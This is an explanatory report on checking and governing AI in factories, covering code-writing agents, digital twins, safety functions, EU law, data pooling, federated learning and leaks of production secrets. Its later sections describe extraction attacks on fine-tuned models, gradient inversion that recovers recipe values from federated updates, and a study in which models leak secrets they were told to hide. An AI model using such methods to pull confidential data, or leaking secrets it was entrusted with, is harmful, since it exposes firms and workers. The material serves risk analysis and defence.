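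Commercial products also check their own work. Siemens's programming agent evaluates its results against the project's requirements and keeps revising them before an engineer sees them, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens launches the Eigen Engineering Agent*. In November 2026 Siemens extended the agent to chemical and pharmaceutical plants, where it also checks existing control logic. These checks should reduce how many errors reach the engineer, but an assessor would still want a second check that doesn't rely on the same model to interpret the requirements.

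An automatic check can also accept faulty programs and reject correct ones. Chen and colleagues ran SemaPLC with the older GPT-4o on their tasks and compared its decisions with their own results. It accepted 75 programs, of which six (8%) were wrong, and rejected 42 that were right. They had to connect the system through an adapter and limit its budget, so it may do better in its normal setting. Even so, a plant that loaded every program it accepted in this test would have loaded the six faulty ones.

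Tu and colleagues leave final acceptance to tests in the plant and to engineers who commission the machine, meaning that they start it up step by step and watch what it does. It is hard to say how many faulty programs this would stop. The people who first wrote the 43 audited tasks missed the errors in them, which suggests that a single reading isn't enough. Time pressure could lead to more missed errors. Midea and KUKA report that the system cuts development time by an average of 45% on projects that usually take one person about a month. One team finished the programs for an urgent order in a day. If the plant also shortens the engineers' review, it weakens the check that matters most when the tests contain the same mistake as the program.

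### Checking schedules with a digital twin

A production schedule is easier to check than a control program because many of its requirements are simple. Software can confirm that no machine has two jobs at once and that each order goes to a machine that can make it. These checks don't require knowing how an AI agent arrived at the plan. A digital twin, like the one that checks the planning agent's proposals at Siemens's Erlangen plant, can also reveal problems that simple rules miss, such as a queue building up at one machine.

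PepsiCo applies the same idea to changes in its plants. According to a Siemens announcement on Business Wire, AI agents simulate and test changes in digital twins that reproduce every machine, conveyor, pallet route and operator path.

A digital twin can only catch errors in the things it represents accurately. If a tool change is set at ten minutes in the twin but takes twenty, the twin will pass a schedule that the plant can't keep. A planner notices the delay and corrects the figure, so this kind of error is tolerable in scheduling, but it would not be if the twin were the only protection for someone standing beside the machine.

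### Limiting the harm with a separate safety function

A model that controls a robot arm keeps producing new movements while the arm moves, which leaves little time to check them. A plant can instead limit what the arm is able to do, using safety functions, the parts of a machine's control system meant to prevent injuries. Sensors in the robot's joints measure the arm's speed, and a safety controller cuts the power if the speed passes a limit. A force limit stops the arm before it presses too hard on someone it touches. A scanner can slow or stop the arm when a person comes close. These functions run on conventional, certified equipment, separate from the computer that runs the model.

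This arrangement lets an assessor work out the worst case. If the speed limit is 250 millimetres a second and the arm stops within a tenth of a second, the arm can travel at most 25 millimetres after the safety controller cuts the power, whatever command the model sent and for whatever reason. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, includes this arrangement, in which a safety function without AI protects people from equipment that AI controls, among its three main cases.

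For injuries caused by the robot's own movement, this is the most convincing reply to the argument from opacity. The plant still has to justify its reliance beforehand, but it is relying on the safety function, which engineers understand.

The reply depends on finding a simple quantity to measure and limit that will keep people safe. Limiting speed and force is not always enough. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a serious cut if the gripper holds sheet metal. A speed limit doesn't prevent the robot from dropping a heavy crate on someone's foot. The plant would have to add a gripper that stays closed when the power fails, or a fence, and a fence removes much of the benefit of a robot that can work beside people. Low limits also slow production, and frequent stops may tempt staff to raise the limits.

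These safety functions don't prevent bad parts. A robot can stay within every limit and still put the wrong component into a gearbox, and limits on the inspection station's movements don't stop a cracked needle from leaving the plant. The nearest equivalent for quality is a separate test later on the line, such as a leak test of the finished injector. That test would catch a needle that leaks immediately but might miss one that will wear out early.

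Sometimes the AI is itself the safety function, as with a camera system that recognises people and stops the machine. If the model overlooks someone, there may be nothing else to stop it. The objection to relying on a model nobody can explain therefore applies fully here, unless a conventional device such as a scanner covers the same area. CISA likewise advises that plants should almost certainly keep language models out of safety decisions.

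### What European law requires

European law also treats AI that protects people differently from AI that does other work. The Machinery Regulation sets health and safety rules that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both laws.

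An AI system in a machine can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The amended definition covers components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of quality control, automation, convenience or performance are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. To be high-risk, the system must also be, or be part of, a product that needs an independent conformity assessment because of a risk to health or safety.

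A camera that stops a robot when it detects a person is clearly a safety component, while one that checks for crooked wrappers is clearly not. Stations that check parts on which someone's safety will later depend, such as brake discs, are harder to classify. Their purpose is quality control, but a defective disc that they miss could injure a driver. The amended law does not specifically settle whether danger from a part that has left the plant counts, and the rule about failures that endanger health could be read either way. A supplier of such a station would be wise to get legal advice before calling it ordinary inspection.

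The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to it directly. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP says a manufacturer should then, in principle, need only one conformity assessment for a machine and its AI safety component, where it might have needed two before.

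| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus is in force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for safety components in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery |

The last two dates are in a European Parliament summary of the Omnibus. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* also gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the new exclusions, including the one for quality control, start to apply.

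The AI Act's high-risk requirements, which the new machinery rules have to reflect, cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Users must also be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly. None of this requires anyone to explain how the model arrives at each decision. The law is therefore consistent with the argument from opacity in requiring justification first, but it accepts kinds of justification other than a full understanding of the model.

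Until August 2028 there will be a gap in the rules. A machine with an AI safety component sold in 2027 must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but the detailed AI requirements may not exist yet. Harmonised standards are technical standards a manufacturer can follow to be presumed to comply with the law. In August 2026 EUROGIP reported that there were none for AI under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers can use any harmonised standards that exist under the AI Act for the same purpose. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments even without harmonised standards. It says they should base these assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also take account of the state of science and technology.

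### Standards for functional safety and AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to a hazard. The 2024 ISO/IEC report covers three cases: conventional protection around AI, AI inside a safety function, and AI that helps engineers design a safety function. A language model that writes the program for a safety controller is an example of the third. If the program is wrong, the protection fails, even though no AI runs on the machine. Checking generated code therefore matters most where the code is meant to protect people from another model's mistakes.

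The report describes risks and methods but doesn't set requirements that a machine could pass or fail, which a series called TS 22440 is meant to add. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance, and its scope covers the same three cases, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The series also deals with security threats that can make an AI system unsafe. The third part, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

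## Why factory training data are scarce, and how firms pool them

A plant needs examples of things going wrong to train a model, measure its escape rate and satisfy a safety assessor. It usually has plenty of other data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Foundation Models (IFMs) for intelligent manufacturing*, describe industrial data as massive and growing, with much of it redundant. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second on a healthy grinding machine collects 864 million a day, nearly all of them alike. The useful examples are missing for four reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

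### Four kinds of missing data

| Why the data are missing | What can help | What won't help |
|---|---|---|
| The event is rare | Detectors that learn from good parts; pooling between plants; staged or synthetic faults | Recording more of the same healthy line |
| Nobody recorded or labelled it | Storing raw data from now on; paying experts to label what is left | A right of access to the data |
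| Formats or context don't match | Common formats; recording the tool, material and speed with each reading | Collecting more data in the old way |
| The owner withholds it | Contracts, legal rights of access, federated learning | Better sensors or more labelling |

Suppose 0.2% of a line's parts are defective and one defect in fifty is a certain kind of crack. The line then produces one such crack in every 25,000 parts, so collecting 100 examples takes 2.5 million parts. At one part every ten seconds, that takes more than nine months of nonstop production. Ten plants with the same production and defect rates could together collect 100 examples in about a month, provided the cracks look alike in all ten.

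Missing records are often impossible to recover. If a plant's database keeps only one average vibration value per minute, a burst of a few milliseconds from a chipped tool is lost. Labels are easier to add later, but only while someone still has the part or a picture of it. A maintenance log may record when a technician changed a bearing but not when the damage began, which is what a model would have to learn.

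Data from two plants may be complete but still incompatible. One plant may log the load on a spindle as a percentage of the motor's rated power and the other in amperes. Engineers can convert between the two if they know the motor's specifications. But without a record of the tool and the steel, they still can't tell whether a high load comes from a dull tool or a harder batch of steel.

Secrecy limits how specialised a model can become. Zhao and colleagues distinguish models for a whole industry, which developers train on public standards and open production logs, from models for a single firm's task. Industry-wide models lack detailed process parameters because manufacturers keep these confidential. A firm can add its own parameters through fine-tuning, but the model will still lack data on faults that only the firm's competitors have seen.

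### Who holds the data from a machine

Data about a single crack may be split among three companies. The plant operator knows the part, the batch of steel and the inspection result. The machine builder knows how the machine is constructed and, if it offers remote maintenance, may receive readings from hundreds of machines of the same type. A software supplier may store the machining program or run the cloud service that carries the readings. To learn which vibrations come before a crack, a model must be trained on the builder's readings matched to the operator's records of rejected parts.

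Until recently, access to a machine's data depended mostly on the contract and on who controlled the connection. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data they generate by using them. The *Data Act* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that enforces the law, lists industrial machinery and production units among the products covered. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the machine, so a plant that has bought a grinding machine can demand the readings that the machine's builder holds, or have them sent to someone else, such as a firm that trains monitoring models.

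The right covers raw data and data processed just enough to make them usable. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), lists temperature, pressure, flow rate and speed as examples. It excludes information that a company has derived through further investment, particularly with complex proprietary algorithms. A plant could therefore obtain the grinder's vibration readings but probably not the builder's estimate of how long the wheel will last. A model can still learn from the readings, but the plant must supply its own labels.

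Builders must also design machines and other connected products put on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily access the data, as Mondaq's *EU Data Act 7 changes set to reshape data use in Europe* explains. Most machines now on production lines predate that duty because factory equipment stays in service for a long time. Their users have the right to data that the builder can readily obtain, but extracting the data may take more work.

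The Act does less for developers of foundation models than for plants. It gives developers a right to a plant's data only if the plant chooses to share them, and it gives nobody a right to a competitor's data. Very large platform companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, can't receive data through the user's right to have them passed on. Machine builders need a contract with the user before they may use non-personal data from the machine, including to train a model.

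### Trade secrets under the Data Act

Builders worry that readings from a machine could reveal how it works. The Act lets them require confidentiality measures before they release a trade secret, and withhold the data if the user doesn't agree to the measures or fails to apply them. Refusing outright is harder because, according to the law firm Freshfields, the builder must show in the individual case that it is "highly likely to suffer serious economic damage" despite the measures. It must also give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority, and the user can complain.

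The same readings contain the plant's secrets, since the speed and pressure of a grinding wheel are part of how a needle is made. The Act protects these secrets mainly by letting the plant decide whether to share the readings.

Lawmakers are now debating the refusal rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further ground for refusal: a high risk that the secret would reach companies in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes the positions as of June 2026. Some member states wanted wider grounds for refusal. A draft opinion from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee would delete the new ground, and a draft from the Parliament's internal market committee would forbid refusals based on general assumptions about a country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments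 to Data Act*, one version would also drop the condition of exceptional circumstances and require only that serious damage be "likely".

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, after which the two will negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The 2023 rule stands until they finish.

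If machine builders could refuse data requests more easily, they might feel safer and connect more machines, which would add to the supply of training data. But they would also more often refuse plants that want data to train their own models. Manufacturers are on both sides of these requests, because a company that builds machines also runs machines that others have built.

It is too early to measure what the Act has done for factories. Three months before it applied, 1% of companies had fully implemented it and 30% had not started, according to a survey by the German industry association Bitkom reported in heise online's *Data Act*. Germany's enforcement law took effect only on 30 May 2026. Even full compliance would only give plants access to data that others withhold. A plant may get a machine builder's readings but still lack information that nobody recorded, such as which tool was in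 the machine.

### The Siemens Data Alliance

Some manufacturers are pooling data voluntarily. On 23 September 2025, Siemens (2025) announced a data alliance with the machine builders Grob, Trumpf, Chiron and Heller, the measuring-equipment maker Renishaw, the engineering group Voith and the machine-tool laboratory of RWTH Aachen University. The members are to exchange engineering, manufacturing and machine data, which Siemens will use to develop its Industrial Foundation Model.

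The first use Siemens names is writing NC programs, which tell a machine tool where to move, how fast to turn and when to change tools. Others are predicting failures of particular machines, adjusting processes while they run and saving energy. Siemens' *Teaching AI to speak the language of Engineering and Manufacturing* describes how a model would read the geometry of a part, recognise features such as holes and pockets, and suggest the tools, the cutting strategy and the paths. A programmer could question the model and change the result.

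For most of these uses, companies have plenty of examples but don't share them. A machine shop, for instance, has a working NC program for every part it has made. The alliance could therefore make real progress on NC programs but do little to improve inspection for rare defects, which needs pictures of bad parts from the plants that make them.

Siemens says that the machine data are anonymised and that the exchange complies with data protection and security standards. The announcement doesn't explain how the members anonymise the data. Removing a customer's name from an NC program is easy, but it protects the owner's identity better than the design, because the program still contains the tool path, from which an engineer can work out the shape of the part. A competitor might recognise an injector needle from its seat angle even without a name attached.

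In *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026), Peter Koerte, who heads Siemens's Smart Infrastructure division, describes the terms on which companies share data with Siemens. The companies get access to the model and can ask for new uses. They keep ownership of their data, which Siemens uses only for training. Koerte argues that these companies have dealt with Siemens for decades and trust it with their data, an advantage that a newer AI company would lack.

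A company that owns its NC programs can still lose its lead if a model trained on them writes equally good programs for everyone. Several members of the alliance compete in machine tools, and the one with the best data gives the most away and has the least to learn from the others. However, Stephan Mayer, who runs Trumpf's machine-tool business, says that mechanical improvements no longer bring significant gains in productivity. Plant Services' *Siemens and machine tool companies agree to share data for AI development* (2025) quotes him as expecting further gains to come largely from software and data, across technologies that no single builder covers. If he is right, a builder that stays out of the alliance to protect its data will fall behind anyway.

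*'Deutschland-Tempo' for industrial AI* (Hannover Messe, 2025) expected first results to appear at the trade fair in spring 2026 if the partners kept up their pace. In October 2026 Forsdick still described the model as in development. Koerte forecast that it could shorten engineering cycles by up to 40%. After a year, the alliance has shown that competitors will agree to share data, but it is still unclear whether the pooled data make a better model than each could train alone. A convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the other members' data, then compare the two versions on programs for parts that neither has seen.

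### Data spaces

The members of a data space agree on rules and formats, but each keeps its own data instead of putting them in a central store. Catena-X, which car makers and their suppliers founded in 2021, is the best-known data space in manufacturing. Each company runs software called a connector and publishes a catalogue of what it offers and on what terms. When another company accepts the terms, the two connectors transfer the data directly. A supplier can therefore give a car maker the history of one batch of brakes without opening its records to the whole industry.

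Catena-X began with tasks such as tracing parts and calculating their carbon footprint, for which a company needs a few specific facts from its suppliers. Training a foundation model, by contrast, takes large amounts of data from many companies, under terms that permit this use. A member might be willing to report a gearbox's carbon footprint but not to share images from its inspection cameras.

A data space helps most with mismatched formats. Catena-X has common descriptions for parts, batches and properties, so a recipient knows what a number refers to. The Siemens alliance would need something similar, since a Grob and a Heller machine don't record the same things in the same way. A data space is weakest at enforcement. A connector can check the terms before it sends a file, but once the file has arrived, the sender can enforce a term such as "not for AI training" only in court.

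### Federated learning

With federated learning, no file has to leave the plant at all. The Data Act itself encourages methods that bring algorithms to the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging:

1. A coordinator sends every plant the same model, with the same parameters, also called weights.
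2. Each plant trains the model for a while on its own data, which changes the weights.
3. Each plant sends its new weights back and keeps its data.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, counting each plant in proportion to its number of samples.
5. The coordinator sends out the average, and the next round begins.

If plant k has n_k samples and returns the weights w_k, and all the plants together have n samples, the new model is

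w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + …

With 900 samples at plant A and 100 at plant B, the formula gives w = 0.9 × w_A + 0.1 × w_B. It weights every sample equally, so the smaller plant has little influence on the result even when its samples are the most informative.

Suppose five of plant B's 100 samples show a hairline crack and none of plant A's do. For simplicity, assume the model rejects a part with a fine dark line when a single weight, which starts at 0, is above 0.5. Training at plant B always brings the weight to 1. After the first round the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the shared model passes cracked parts that plant B's own model would have rejected.

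If nothing at plant A looks like a crack, its training does not change the weight it receives, and the weight rises from round to round. But if plant A's good parts have harmless grinding lines that resemble cracks, its training pushes the weight back to 0 each round.

| Round | Weight if plant A has nothing similar | Weight if plant A has harmless lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
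| 7 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

In the first case, the shared model doesn't pick up plant B's knowledge until the seventh round, and in the second it never does. Overall accuracy would hardly show this, because missing all five cracks in 1,000 samples lowers it by only half a percentage point. The example is harsher than most real cases, because a real network has many weights and may find another feature that separates cracks from grinding lines. Putting all 1,000 pictures in one place wouldn't necessarily help, since five cracks would still be few. But engineers could then give the cracks more weight and compare the two kinds of line, which nobody can do in a federated system.

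Counting both plants equally would raise the weight in the second case to 0.5, which is exactly the limit, and a small plant's careless labels would then do as much damage as a large plant's. Plant B can also fine-tune the shared model on its own samples, which brings the weight back to 1 and protects plant B. Plant A would still miss its first crack, even though it took part to be warned of faults it had not yet seen.

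*Federated Learning for Predictive Maintenance and Quality Inspection in Industrial Applications* (Pruckovskaja, Weissenfeld and colleagues, 2023) compared federated training with training on pooled data and separate training at each site, using four datasets, one of them from a real quality inspection. Federated learning was a good substitute for the other two only in some cases, and the result depended heavily on how the data were spread across the sites, which agrees with the example. A plant thinking of joining should compare the shared model with one trained only on its own data, for each type of fault, before relying on an average.

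Foundation models are slow to send because they are so large. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and each plant would have to receive and return that much in every training round. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, one transfer takes almost 20 minutes. Plants can avoid most of this by leaving the large model unchanged, training a small set of added weights, and sending only those.

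Federated learning helps when firms won't share their data, because each plant trains the model on its own data and shares only the model updates. It also helps when faults are rare, if the plants have similar faults. Every site needs labelled data, and mismatched formats are harder to notice because no engineer can look at all the data together. The updates can also reveal something about the data used to produce them, so keeping the raw files on site does not by itself keep their contents secret.

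### Synthetic defects and staged faults

A plant with too few pictures of defects can make artificial ones, most easily by altering pictures of good parts. In *CutPaste* (2021), Li, Sohn and colleagues cut a patch out of a good picture, pasted it elsewhere in the same picture, and trained a network to tell altered pictures from untouched ones. The patches don't look like real defects, but the network learns to detect interruptions in a surface. On MVTec AD, it gave a defective picture a higher anomaly score than a good one in 96.6% of comparisons, though its training included no real defects. When the network was trained from scratch, without pretraining on general photographs, the method beat earlier ones by 3.1 percentage points.

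This is a real gain, but a year later the conventional detector PatchCore reached up to 99.6% on the same set after training without any real or artificial defects. Good parts may therefore be enough to train a model to decide whether a part is unusual. Synthetic defects are more useful where the model has to name the type of flaw, as Bosch's written rules require, because a model can't learn to tell a scratch from a dent by seeing only perfect needles.

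Two other methods produce more realistic pictures. Engineers can add a scratch to a computer model made from a part's design data, then render it with the lighting and camera angle they choose. They then know exactly which pixels are defective, so nobody has to mark them. Siemens's generated pictures of circuit boards serve a similar purpose. The second method is to train an image generator on pictures of the few real defects a plant has, then use it to produce hundreds of variants.

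The variants are limited by the pictures they are made from. A generator that starts from Bosch's 27 pictures of one flaw type may vary the position, size and lighting, but it has no information about forms of the flaw missing from those pictures. If every pasted scratch has a slightly sharp edge, a network trained on these images may learn to detect the edge and miss real scratches without one. Tests will not reveal this failure if their pictures come from the same generator.

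So a plant can train on synthetic defects but has to test on real ones, because even a perfect score on generated cracks would put no upper limit on the escape rate for real cracks.

To obtain fault data for machine monitoring, engineers can damage a machine on purpose or simulate the fault. Case Western Reserve University in Ohio published a widely used set of vibration data from bearings into which researchers had burned pits roughly 0.2 to 1 millimetre wide with electric sparks. At the Cranfield rig on which Li and Zhao tested their diagnoses, researchers produced blockages by closing valves. The researchers knew each fault and when it started, so these data have the labels that maintenance logs lack. But a clean pit on an otherwise new bearing differs from months of wear, during which the lubricant also ages and neighbouring parts loosen.

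Engineers can simulate faults that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage in a real plant. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers at the Eastman company published in 1993, has 20 programmed disturbances, such as a sticking valve or a change in the temperature of the cooling water, and researchers have tested monitoring methods on it ever since. But a simulation can't supply examples of faults its builders didn't think of. If a real valve sticks because of a deposit that the equations leave out, its signals may look quite different from the simulated ones.

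## How production secrets can leak through a model

A competitor could learn most from the real fault records that no simulation can replace. A plant risks exposing these records when it sends a picture to an outside provider, trains a model that others will use, or lets an assistant search its files.

### What production data reveal

A recipe is the set of machine settings used to make a part, such as the grinding wheel's speed, its feed rate and the coolant flow. Anyone can buy an injector needle and measure it, but they won't learn the recipe that way, and it may have taken years of trials to find. *Transforming Remanufacturing Automation with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of plants that restore used products, lists the sensitive data such models would handle: product designs, process parameters, production records, financial information and personal details.

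| Data | What an outsider could work out |
|---|---|
| Recipes | How to make the part without the years of trials |
| Tolerances (permitted deviations) | Which dimensions matter and how precise the machines must be |
| Yields (the share of good parts) | What a part costs to make, and how far the firm could lower its price |
| Customers' drawings and machining programs | The shape of a product that the customer may not have announced |
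| Station logs with times and logins | How fast each person works and when they take breaks |

Some figures reveal little until someone combines them. A line that makes one part every ten seconds for two eight-hour shifts produces 5,760 parts a day. A customer who also knows the price of the machine and the local wages can estimate the cost of each part.

The station logs are personal data, and the other items in the table are usually trade secrets. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can sue someone who obtains or uses it unlawfully, but a court cannot make a published recipe secret again. A firm that lets staff paste recipes into any chatbot may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps.

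Personal data are any information about an identifiable living person, whether or not it has commercial value. The firm needs a legal ground to use them even if they never leave the building, and workers can ask to see them. Personal data and production secrets therefore need different protections. Removing names and exact times from a log may protect a worker, but anyone who reads the log can still see the grinding speed. Keeping the log on a locked server protects the speed without making it lawful to rank workers with a model. One line in a log can be both a production secret and personal data, because anyone with the shift roster can tell who was running the machine.

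### What Samsung employees entered into ChatGPT

Secrets can leak when an employee sends them to an outside provider. In the best-known case, Samsung Electronics lifted a ban on ChatGPT on 11 March 2023, according to The Register. In less than 20 days, its semiconductor division leaked information about equipment twice and about a meeting once, according to *Concerns turned into reality* (Dissent, 2023), a partial translation of the original Economist Korea report.

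CIO Dive describes the three cases. One employee entered faulty source code from a program that downloads equipment measurements and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked for a better version. The third transcribed a meeting recording and asked for minutes. The Register writes that the leaked secrets included yield data, but the translation mentions only the contents of programs related to measurement, yield and defects. Such a program could show how Samsung analyses its yields without containing any figures.

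The division then said it would investigate the staff involved and limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, enough for about 1,000 English letters or 340 Korean characters. The limit stops an employee from pasting in a long program at once, but the employee could still send it in pieces, and a recipe with twenty values would easily fit in one prompt.

On 28 April Samsung went further in a different division, which makes phones and appliances. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) reports that staff there could no longer use ChatGPT or similar chatbots at work, or enter work-related company information into them elsewhere. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) adds that violations could lead to dismissal and that Samsung called the ban temporary. Samsung imposed the ban because it could not retrieve or delete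 what staff had entered, which was stored on outside servers. It also feared that other users might see the information (The Japan Times, 2023).

The chip division, where the leaks had happened, did not ban the tools. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Announces Internal Work Support Solution, Banning ChatGPT Use* reports that the division limited the size of prompts and warned staff about misuse. Song (2026), in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, describes a complete ban, but the two accounts from the time are more likely to be right.

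Samsung has since reversed its policy. It had already relaxed its limits by May 2025, according to Farooqui (2025). On 12 June 2026 it opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to the phone and appliance division, while keeping its own model, Gauss, which connects to the company's internal systems. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, wrote that the chip division had no date yet for access. A day later Song (2026), in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'*, reported that the division was already using Claude and would add ChatGPT that month. TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* supports Song's account, reporting that System LSI, a Samsung chip unit, offered Anthropic's programming agent to its software developers in May and later extended it to chip design and verification.

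On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and listed manufacturing among the uses. Samsung still builds some tools itself, but no longer always to protect secrets. In November, its chip division was considering replacing its main yield-analysis tool, possibly with in-house AI. Lee (2026), in *Samsung weighs in-house AI as foreign software fees surge*, attributes this to the rising price of foreign software.

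### What is known about the harm

The three employees' text reached OpenAI's servers. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI trained a model on it, whether anyone outside Samsung read it, or whether a competitor gained from it. *ChatGPT leaking Samsung chip secrets is iceberg's tip* (Clarke, 2023) says that the chatbot had begun to share Samsung's information, but the translated report describes only what staff had entered. Farooqui concludes that some source code became part of ChatGPT's data, because AI companies use such input for training. OpenAI's 2023 terms for the web version allowed such training, but that is not evidence that OpenAI trained on this code.

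Samsung's fear of disclosure to other users had some basis. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, CIO Dive reports, though nobody has linked that bug to Samsung's secrets. Leaks by former employees are better documented. Song describes a series of cases in which people left Samsung and its rival SK Hynix for Chinese chipmakers and leaked technology. Samsung's ChatGPT case is good evidence that staff will send secrets to a tool that helps them, but it provides little evidence of how much damage follows.

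### Training data that a model can repeat

A model can also reproduce passages from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly word-for-word passages of books from commercial models and, in a few cases, whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study mostly used books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily, so an average book would probably be harder to extract.

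Models memorise text more readily when it appears often in the training data, as a famous novel does through copies and quotations on the internet. A plant's recipe should not be on the internet at all, but it may appear in every record that the plant uses for fine-tuning, so the model may memorise it too.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an experiment that a plant could copy. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on emails from the energy company Enron, varying how often each target item appeared. They gave each model the text that came before a phone number and had it continue with the most likely words. A plant could add a few invented recipes to its own data, some once and some a hundred times, and prompt the fine-tuned model in the same way. If the model completes an invented wheel speed correctly, the real ones are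 at risk. They could still be at risk if it fails, because a better prompt might succeed.

Many firms fine-tune a model by training only a small set of added weights. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation increased with the size of this set and then levelled off, so using a smaller set may reduce it somewhat.

*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes another attack, which compares the fine-tuned model with the original. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to text from the fine-tuning data. If the original model assigns a 2% probability to 3,000 revolutions a minute as the speed for a certain steel, and the fine-tuned model assigns it 90%, the attacker can infer that the number came from the plant's data.

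The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that attacks on fine-tuning data often assume the attacker has the weights of both the original model and the fine-tuned one. A plant is therefore safer from these attacks if it keeps its fine-tuned weights private. But if a machine builder fine-tunes an open model on one customer's programs and installs it at a competitor's plant, the competitor could obtain both sets of weights.

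The experiments with books and emails come from research settings. They do not show how well a model memorises long series of sensor readings, which look very different from prose.

### What an update in federated learning gives away

The weight changes that a plant sends out in federated learning can still contain the data it keeps back. Take a very simple model that predicts the error in a needle's diameter, y, from the wheel speed x₁ and the feed rate x₂:

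y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b to make the prediction better. Let g be the rate at which the model's loss, the measure of how wrong it is, rises with y, and let η be the size of the training step. After one step on one record, the changes are

Δw₁ = −ηg × x₁, Δw₂ = −ηg × x₂, Δb = −ηg

The coordinator receives all three changes and can divide the first two by the third to recover x₁ and x₂. If the changes are 0.06, 0.016 and 0.02, then x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0.8. The coordinator now knows that the plant's wheel turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute and advances 0.8 millimetres a minute.

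Training on many records usually obscures the individual values, because the division then gives only a weighted average of them. But if the plant uses the same recipe for every needle, the average speed is the exact speed in the recipe, so averaging doesn't hide it.

With a large network, the attacker has to search for inputs that would have produced the same update. Zhu, Liu and Han at MIT did this in 2019 and recovered training pictures almost pixel for pixel from updates based on up to eight pictures. They used public image collections and updates from a single training step. A plant normally trains for many steps before it sends an update, which makes pictures harder to recover.

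Encryption can stop the coordinator from seeing any single plant's update. *Empowering Manufacturers with Privacy-Preserving AI Tools* (2025) describes MyDataCan, a platform that combines federated learning with homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data. It can run an analysis on a temporary virtual computer and destroy that computer afterwards. This protects the data during the calculation, but each analysis also helps to train the platform's algorithms, which remain after the computer is destroyed. If only two plants take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's.

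### An assistant that shows documents to the wrong employee

An internal assistant can expose a secret to someone inside the company because software searches the company's files and adds the documents it finds to the model's context, the text the model works from. If the search covers every file, a temporary worker who asks about coolant may get an answer taken from a confidential recipe.

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a technician asks a routine question and receives part of another user's confidential data. Laboratory tests of whether a model reveals confidential information in its context provide better evidence, but they used no factory documents.

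*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret, told them to hide it, and asked them to write about something else. All seven models tested leaked. Guesses based on the writing were right more often than chance, up to 79% of the time. In one example, a model that had been told of a company's money troubles used phrases such as "sufficient capital" in an unrelated report. A stronger instruction to avoid the subject made most models stay away from it so consistently that its absence was a clue. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not leak in this way, while larger ones did. Short jokes revealed almost nothing.

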